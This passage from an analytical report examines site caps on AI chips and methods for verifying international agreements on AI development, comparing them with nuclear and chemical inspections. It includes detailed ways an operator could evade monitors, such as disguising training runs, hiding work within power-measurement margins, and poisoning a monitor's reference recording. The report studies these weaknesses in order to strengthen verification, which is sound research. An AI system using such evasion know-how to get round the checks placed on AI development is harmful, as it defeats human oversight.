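| 3 times | 4 months | 6 weeks | 890 H100s |
| 6 times | 2 months | 10 days | 220 H100s |
| 16 times | 23 days | 34 hours | 31 H100s |
| 60 times | 6 days | 2.4 hours | 2 H100s |

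The cap would remain useful for a couple of years at the lowest figure, but at the highest it would be almost useless before most treaties could enter into force.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. If savings in computation also accumulated twice as fast, they would reach 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, and the year's warning would shrink to ten days within one year instead of two.

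### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Figures that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 suggest that 10^26 operations is a poor threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many considerably fewer (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they were released.

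Training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would take less than four months at a site with 8,000 H100s. So a cap that seems to give a year's warning of a leading model may already give much less.

The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for most agreements that depend on checking computing power. Plan A, for example, would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes that every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored. If leading models need less computation than outsiders thought, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10^26. That is a fair correction, but the next generation of methods should bring those results within reach of smaller clusters too, so the problem is only delayed.

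Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures the result of training rather than the effort put into it, so better algorithms would not weaken such a limit in the same way. But it does not reflect the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors also could not check it by visiting a site, as they could a chip count.

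### Lowering the cap on a schedule

The obvious way to counter erosion is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. Anthropic described a legal threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At a sixfold yearly reduction in the compute required, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about fifteen months of progress.

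How often governments lower the cap affects how high it can start. Suppose they want at least a year's warning at all times. If they lower the cap once a year, it has to start at about 1,300 H100s to still be low enough when the next cut comes. If they lower it every three months, it can start at 5,100, but each site has to remove 36 percent of its chips every quarter. Iran's confidential enrichment plan provided for a similar adjustment every eight months. Inspectors could base that adjustment on the measured output of the centrifuges, whereas a new training method may exist only in one company's code.

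Who sets the limit is just as important. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower the size limit immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, and either could veto it. If they disagreed, the limit would return to the earlier, higher figure. Governments could avoid this by writing cuts to the limit into the agreement and requiring a vote to cancel them, as with the restoration of UN sanctions on Iran.

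A falling cap eventually becomes too low to enforce against hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, without deliberate concealment, governments can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s, mainly because satellites can see the large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better.

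A cap of 8,000 would start slightly below that size. With a sixfold saving each year, it would have to fall to 1,000 after about 14 months and to 100 after about 29. Lowering the cap preserves the warning time at declared sites, but a secret site the size of the cap becomes harder to find as the cap falls.

Governments could also try to slow the research itself. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit work on better training methods, because they think a limit on chips alone would fail. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Such a ban would keep the cap effective for longer, but it would be far more intrusive than counting chips. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

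### A single permitted facility

Another approach would follow the chemical treaty's rule of one small production plant. Each country could do the most dangerous AI work at one declared site of limited size, and the same work anywhere else would be a violation. Inspectors could concentrate on that site, and the ban on other sites would still apply as algorithms improved.

No proposal quite does this. The nearest is probably *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint project. Countries without certified regulation would not be allowed to import advanced chips. But the project would aim to build the most advanced models, so it would probably need one of the largest computing sites in the world. By contrast, the chemical plant can be small because governments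 need only a little nerve agent for protective work.

The closest AI equivalent to that protective work would be a site where researchers train risky models in order to study them. The draft by Scher and colleagues could allow such a site, since its technical body could approve runs above 10^24 operations for safety evaluations and other uses it considered safe.

Keeping an AI site small would not limit the damage in the way that keeping a chemical plant small does. If a plant makes 10 kg of nerve agent, at most 10 kg can be stolen, and making more takes more time and ingredients. Once a site has trained a dangerous model, the model can be copied as many times as storage allows, and thieves could take it without removing any chips. A size limit would still slow each training run, but the security of the finished model would matter more than the site's capacity.

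Restricting dangerous work to a single facility is the better design if governments can agree on what counts as dangerous and can detect such work elsewhere. Otherwise, a cap meant to gain time is more useful because it slows every large training run, whatever its purpose. That also means it affects much more legitimate business.

### The problem of civilian demand

Unlike plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals, AI sites serve very large numbers of civilian customers, and demand is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

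A cap of 8,000 H100s per site would spread the existing 20.2 million chips over at least 2,500 sites. At the OPCW's planned rate of 241 industry inspections a year, inspectors would take more than ten years to visit each one once. If the cap then fell to 220, there would be about 92,000 sites. Companies would have to build them, staff them and connect them to the power grid, even though fewer large sites could do the same work more cheaply. Splitting up the chips would also lose the main advantage of consolidation, which is that inspectors can watch a large share of the world's computing power in a few places.

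Defenders of a cap can reply that most customers do not need a giant site. A small group of chips can answer a chatbot user's question on its own, while the chips in a training run must exchange data with one another. A size limit therefore restricts training much more than ordinary use.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes advantage of this difference without limiting the size of the building. It would let chips communicate quickly within groups of 128 H100s and slow the links between groups. A site with 8,000 H100s would contain about 62 groups, each large enough to run existing models efficiently. The groups could serve separate customers, but training a large new model across them would be difficult. The calculation is illustrative and uses one 2024 model, Llama 3.1 405B, and one way of dividing up the training work. Setting a real limit would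 require considering other models and other ways of dividing the work.

Consumer devices could probably stay outside the rules for now. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Nobody could recruit that many in secret. Plan A says this could change if production of consumer hardware grew enough. Better algorithms would have the same effect.

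Scher and colleagues would let existing AI services continue, but they admit that their agreement would give up some benefits of better models and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those sacrifices are justified if they are right about the danger. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, the comparison with sarin fails, because society loses very little without more nerve agent but might lose a great deal without better medical or scientific AI.

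Scher and colleagues also answer the objection that leaving the chips in place makes breakout too quick. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the researchers prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing models. The JCPOA's negotiators made a similar compromise when they let Iran store its surplus centrifuges.

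The case for a site cap is therefore strongest when the cap backs up rules about training. If an operator ignored those rules or expelled the inspectors, a smaller site would give other governments more time to respond. If the cap were the only rule, it would be either loose enough for a dangerous training run to finish quickly or tight enough to disrupt services that nobody wants to ban.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, rather than the size of a site. Companies could use the rest of their computing power for safety research and some kinds of product development. Doubtful cases would count as capabilities work, because companies would have an incentive to label such work as something else. This limit would suit civilian demand better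 than a site cap, but enforcing it would require checking what the chips were used for.

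## Checking an AI site with nuclear and chemical methods

An inspector can count the chips at an AI site much as an IAEA inspector counts centrifuges. Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder, and researchers have worked on it seriously only since about 2023. That year Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log snapshots of their work for inspectors to check later, and Mauricio Baker searched nuclear arms control for methods that could be used in AI treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, listed ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres.

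*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later paper by Baker and four colleagues, divides the inspectors' job into three checks: that the operator's declarations are true and describe permitted work, that the known chips did nothing else, and that no large group of chips is hidden elsewhere. A cheater will target the weakest check. The paper describes six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could use the last three fairly soon, but that a determined state could evade the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems.

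### Counting and registering chips

The simplest measure is a register of every chip's serial number, owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as highly feasible within a year if governments let inspectors in.

Inspectors would have to sample from both the register and the racks. If they pick serial numbers from the register and look for the chips, they learn whether any have gone missing. But a site that breaks a cap has extra chips, and inspectors will find those only by picking chips from the racks and looking them up in the register. If a site has 8,000 registered chips and 400 unregistered ones, a random pick of 60 chips from the racks has a 95 percent chance of including at least one unregistered chip.

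Inspectors can only sample rooms they know about. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants for hidden rooms and pipes, partly by visiting during construction, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing the same at data centres. It also suggests using tamper-evident cameras to show whether anyone moves chips in or out, which would be a small change because data centres already use security cameras.

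An operator could copy a serial number onto a second chip. Nvidia's H100 contains a secret digital key that could identify it more reliably, but it is unclear how well the key would withstand attack by a government that had the chip in its laboratory. A chip with a secure key could also prove roughly where it is by answering timed signals from servers around the world. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the signal and reply take 5 milliseconds in total, the chip is within 500 km of the server.

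Timed signals could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip to another continent. *Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, assesses such methods as a way to enforce American export controls, which large-scale smuggling has undermined. But timed signals cannot show which of two neighbouring buildings holds a chip, so they are little use for checking a site cap.

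### Storing surplus chips under seal

If a cap fell from 8,000 H100s to 1,000, each site at the old limit would have 7,000 surplus chips. These would have cost about $210 million, at roughly $30,000 each. Owners would probably resist scrapping them, as Iran would have resisted scrapping its centrifuges.

The IAEA's seals and cameras would work on crates of chips, although no agreement has yet called for this. As in Iran, the owner could take the equipment back, and technicians could probably reinstall the servers within weeks if the site still had power and cooling for them. Storing the chips far from any building with spare power and cooling would be safer.

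Old chips in storage would still pose a risk, because better algorithms would let them train more capable models than they could when they were put there.

### Following chips and memory from the factory

In Iran the IAEA monitored rotors and uranium ore so that a secret plant would also need secret supplies. The chip industry suits this method better than the centrifuge industry did. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on specialised lithography machines that can also be tracked. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could compare a factory's memory purchases with its reported chip output. If it bought enough memory for 100,000 chips but reported making 80,000, they could ask it to account for the difference.

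*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because keeping track of chips is easier than finding them after losing track. The main gap is the millions of chips that manufacturers have already sold. Any that an owner hid before the first inventory would never enter the records, as with Iran's rotors.

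Growth would shrink this gap. If the computing power of chips sold keeps rising 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for recent years, about 60 percent of the world's total at any time will be less than a year old. If an agreement stopped that growth, the untracked chips would remain a large share of the total.

### Power and cooling

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. A site with 8,000 of them therefore needs about 11 megawatts. If its meter shows 15 megawatts, inspectors have good reason to look for more chips.

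The operator might run a second cable around the meter, but nearly all the electricity becomes heat that must be removed from the building. If cooling water warms by 10°C as it passes through the site, removing 11 megawatts takes about 260 litres a second. A higher flow at the same temperatures would suggest that the site was using power the meter wasn't recording.

Power is a much poorer guide to how many operations the chips have performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter would miss. The energy an operation takes depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work cheaply, let inspectors assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. Leaving aside a smaller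 term for overheads such as fans, and provided the chips have enough free time, the hidden work as a share of the site's capacity can reach

h × (r₁ − r₀)/r₂,

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work fills, r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy that a declared operation might take, and r₂ is the least that a hidden operation might take. Suppose the declared work fills half the capacity at 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy per operation, and hidden work takes 0.5 units. The operator could then hide 0.5 × 0.4/0.5, or 40 percent of capacity.

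Measurements on Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, gave a worst case of 116 percent. The figure can exceed 100 because the A100 performs twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic the operator might declare. The worst case may not be achievable in practice, but a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work hid at least 41 percent. The strictest set of additional checks, which included re-running the declared work at the clock speed and voltage inspectors had observed, reduced the worst case to 5.9 percent.

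If the same percentages held for a site of 8,000 H100s, 41 percent would be about 3,300 chips, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in two and a half years. At 5.9 percent, the run would take 17 years. A power meter is therefore useful for checking a site cap, but it is of little use against hidden training without the other checks.

### Cables and switches

The cables in a data centre resemble the pipes in a cascade, because the connections largely determine what the machines can do together. Inspectors caught the undeclared change at Fordow by comparing the pipes with Iran's description, and they could similarly compare a data centre's cables with reference photographs. However, photographs would not show whether an operator had used a software command to reroute data through the same cables.

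A physical limit on link speed avoids that problem. The proposal to slow the links between groups of 128 H100s works because serving text requires sending little data. Suppose a group serves 1,000 customers at 50 tokens a second each, and each token takes 200 bytes to send. The outgoing traffic is 0.08 gigabits a second, so a limit of 0.1 gigabits a second would be enough.

The simplest way to train a model with 405 billion parameters across several groups, however, requires them to exchange an update for every parameter at each step, about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. At 0.1 gigabits a second, one exchange takes 18 hours, and 10,000 exchanges take about 20 years. If a training method exchanged only a hundredth as much data, they would take eleven weeks.

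*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that engineers could build such limits with minor changes to existing equipment. The limits are attractive because inspectors would not need to see any code, but governments would have to keep tightening them as training methods improved. The limits also would not stop an operator from training a smaller model within one group.

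### Facility agreements

Lawyers and engineers could now draft an AI version of the OPCW's standard facility agreement. It could list the chips, describe the floor plan and network layout, specify where the sensors go, and set how much notice inspectors give.

The chemical treaty's rule of 180 days' notice would work for changes to buildings and power supplies, but an AI company may change its software several times a day. The agreement would have to keep the hardware fixed and require the operator to log what it runs.

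*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such a log for companies that promise to spend less of their computing power on making AI more capable. Each entry would record the type of work, the user, the model and the chip-hours. Dean and Larsen think basic logs would be too easy to falsify, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. In their example, the share spent on improving AI falls from 66 to 20 percent, so an error of that size would not hide the fact that a company had ignored its promise. The 6 percent figure comes from an argument about possible attacks, and auditors have not yet tested it on a company.

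### Why chips leave no trace of training

An enrichment monitor works by measuring the uranium, which reflects what the centrifuges have done, and traces of uranium on the walls may last for years. A chip, by contrast, is physically much the same after a month of training a model as after a month of answering customers. The trained model is a file, which the operator can copy elsewhere and then delete from the site.

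Chip activity alone does not show whether an AI site is training models or serving customers, because both can keep chips busy. Depending on the job, a chip may run at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak speed.

Inspectors who return to an enrichment plant after a month away can still measure the uranium. At an AI site, they cannot measure what a chip did last month, so they have to catch training while it is happening or rely on records that the operator cannot change afterwards. A gap in monitoring is therefore more serious at an AI site than at an enrichment plant.

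Staff are the closest substitute for swabs, because they can report on training that ended long ago. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would report it. A government that wanted to cheat would use a small, carefully vetted team, and with 20 people the chance falls to 18 percent. AI that can do more of the research would make small teams easier to run.

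### Detecting training from electrical signals

Training looks different from other work while it is running. Power use drops each time the chips exchange results, about once a second in a large run. Serving customers doesn't produce this regular pattern because their requests arrive irregularly.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two earlier tests of automatic classifiers and adds a third experiment. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current going into a chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips themselves. The table compares these results with a simulation of a meter for a whole data centre.

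| Method | Tested on | Without disguise | Against the hardest disguise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current sensor and classifier | Real chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with a second test |
| Chip's own readings and classifier | Nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Current sensor and recordings of permitted work | One H200 | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% |
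| Power meter for a data centre | Simulated data | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute periods, 87% of day-long runs |

The classifiers did worst against disguised versions of low-rank adaptation, a form of further training that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added parameters. They had been trained on examples of training, so they could fail to detect a disguise that was not in those examples.

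In Kimpson's method, inspectors first record the current while a chip does permitted work, and software later flags anything that looks different, so the method needs no examples of cheating. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200, a newer relative of the H100. It included five disguises, such as alternating training with customer requests or running both at once. In one test, the software detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds.

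The reference recording is the weak point. Software uses part of it, about 28 minutes in this experiment, to set the alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to that part made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, and caused no alarms during permitted work. If inspectors tested the monitor with undisguised training, it would still appear to work, because it would flag more than 99 percent of that training. Inspectors use the monitor to find out what the chip is doing, but to rely on it they would already have to be sure what the chip was doing throughout the recording.

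False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At the same rate, a site with 8,000 chips would produce about 900 an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raise alarms at once, since a large training run would set off thousands, but an operator could then use a smaller group of chips. The experiment used a tiny model of 168 million parameters and did not test disguises adjusted to evade this monitor.

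A single power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. Their software tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down, using a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Only one of eight disguises defeated the software, and it required the operator to greatly vary the amount of work in each training step.

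In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to get an equally good model, so a run that takes a year at a capped site would take about two to four years. The meter still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs over a full day.

These figures are promising, but the simulation made the task fairly easy. The hidden run used nine-tenths of the power that went to the site's AI work, and the meter was not meant to detect the smaller runs in the background. It would also react to any other work with a similar rhythm. A trial at a real data centre, with a team paid to evade the meter, would be more useful than further simulations.

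### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors can also check an operator's records by repeating some of the work. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. An inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the first using the declared data and code, and checks whether the result matches the second. To check records of customer use, the inspector runs the same model on a recorded request and compares its answer with the recorded one.

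A small sample is enough to expose widespread lying. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance, no matter how many records there are.

Inspectors have to allow some difference when matching results, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. An operator may try to hide false records within that margin. An operator could also submit code that copies the expected answer out of the data instead of calculating it. Researchers have proposed further tests, such as making the operator use the training data in a random order it did not choose, but have tried them only in limited experiments.

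Re-running also cannot reveal work that the operator left out of the records. To detect it, inspectors have to add up the verified work and check whether it accounts for all the time the chips were active. Suppose they assume that chips can run at 50 percent of peak speed, while an honest but less skilled operator manages 40 percent. At a site with 8,000 chips, the recorded work would then account for only 80 percent of the chip time, leaving the equivalent of 1,600 chips unaccounted for. If inspectors lower their assumption to 40 percent, an operator that secretly achieves 50 percent can use the equivalent of 1,600 chips for hidden work. Power readings and the current sensors could narrow this range.

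*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to stop operators from rewriting their records. The device sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world and calculates a hash of all the data passing through, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator keeps the data and inspectors keep the hashes, so inspectors can later ask for any piece of data and check it against its hash. The device also removes places where an operator could hide a message, such as the exact timing of the data packets.

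Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared, but its designers expected a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of secret training out of the building, not to prevent the training itself. This also requires guards at the doors, because a model with 405 billion parameters fits on a portable drive. An operator might still use the secret model inside the site.

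Cryptographic proofs are another kind of record. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that proves that a particular model produced a particular response. Its designers suggest that such proofs could help verify agreements to pace AI development. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing the response. Proving every response is therefore impractical, but proving one in a thousand would add less than 10 percent to the load. The proofs would replace some re-running, but neither method can show that the chips did nothing else.

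### Keeping model weights and customer data private

A developer whose model cost billions of dollars will not give inspectors a copy of its weights to re-run. Managed access at a chemical plant protects secrets by covering sensitive items and limiting what inspectors see, but a computer has to read the weights to check them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes trusted clusters, which are small groups of computers that both sides secure. The inspectors supply and guard the machines, so they can trust the results. The operator controls the room and everything that leaves it, so it knows its model stays inside. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals, and guards would check people for storage devices on the way out.

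Restricting what each check reports limits how much information can leak. If each check returns only a yes or a no, 3,200 checks reveal 400 bytes. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about two billion times as much. Inspectors would need more detail to investigate a suspicious result, and the two sides would have to agree in advance how much more.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines a trusted cluster with network hashes. The operator stores the evidence, inspectors challenge random pieces of it, and the trusted cluster produces a report in a format that both sides have approved. Customers would bear some of the burden, because the operator would have to keep their messages for as long as inspectors might ask for them.

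Security features in the AI chips could do the same job without a separate cluster. Britain's AI Security Institute has used a version of these features to run confidential tests with Anthropic. But a government could spend years attacking chips in its own buildings, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. If the chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

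Even a sensor on a power cable could reveal a company's secrets. Researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic signals of the chips running them. Kimpson's probe takes about 200,000 readings a second, while the proposed meter for a whole building needs two a second. The slower meter is probably easier for a company to accept, which is another reason to test it first.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

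Specialists in nuclear weapons have criticised how AI researchers use their field. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, Panda (2026) objects that these researchers often confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material with arms control. Arms control treaties let rival governments check limits on each other's weapons, sometimes with inspectors in the factories and sometimes entirely from a distance.

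A site cap would combine both kinds of rule. A limit on the number of chips at a site is like a limit on missiles, which rivals can count. Checking a rule against training on those chips is like the IAEA's task, but without the nuclear material that makes that task possible.

Panda and McKeon also argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with a good example, the test-ban talks of 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal, because distant instruments could not reliably tell those tests from earthquakes.

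Another objection is that computing power has far more ordinary uses than nuclear material. Cankaya and colleagues make this point and conclude that AI therefore needs better verification. A critic could equally conclude that the inspections would be too intrusive to accept. Nuclear inspectors visit a few hundred plants that mostly do one thing, while AI sites hold the private messages and business secrets of millions of customers.

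The defenders mostly reply that verification is necessary even if it is difficult. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control would fail without a way to check it, as nuclear disarmament would. That is true, but it does not show that such a way exists. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* makes a better argument, which is that nuclear verification also had to be developed, and the United States funded years of research under Project Vela to learn how to detect distant nuclear tests. Amodo hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment and stands to gain from more verification research, but the history supports its argument.

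Better verification tools could also make governments more willing to sign an agreement. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investment in verification now can affect which agreements are possible later. David (in Somerville) (2026) gives one reason in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a non-specialist. With today's tools, governments that agreed to pause training would probably have to shut data centres down and monitor them with inspectors and satellites. Tools that can distinguish training from customer service would let the data centres run again, so governments would give up much less by signing.

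Panda and McKeon want AI researchers to keep borrowing methods from arms control. They recommend preparing the technical work before a political opening appears, and propose an exchange between experts in AI and arms control. A good precedent is the work of American and Soviet scientists who measured nuclear tests at each other's test sites in 1988.

The table sets out how each practice might carry over to an AI site.

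| Practice | What it measured originally | AI counterpart | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting machines | Installed centrifuges | Chip register and random checks | Possible within a year | Misses hidden rooms |
| Sealed storage | Spare centrifuges | Surplus chips in sealed crates | Seals and cameras exist | The owner can take the chips back |
| Monitoring parts and ore | Supplies for a secret plant | Tracking chips and memory from factories | Possible for new chips if factories admit inspectors | Millions of chips already sold |
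| Enrichment monitoring | Uranium-235 in the gas | Current and power sensors | Tested on single chips and in simulation | No lasting trace, and disguises may work |
| Checking pipes | Connections between cascades | Cable checks and speed limits | Needs minor changes to equipment | New training methods need less data |
| Material accounts | Chemicals made, used and stored | Chip-hour logs and re-running samples | Limited experiments | Inefficient work can look like hidden work |
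| Swabs | Uranium dust | Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Managed access | Signs of banned work, with secrets covered | Trusted clusters, hashes and proofs | Designs and early prototypes | Each side must trust equipment the other could tamper with |
| Facility agreements | A plant's declared design and use | Standard agreement for AI sites | Drafting could start now | Software changes too fast to declare in advance |
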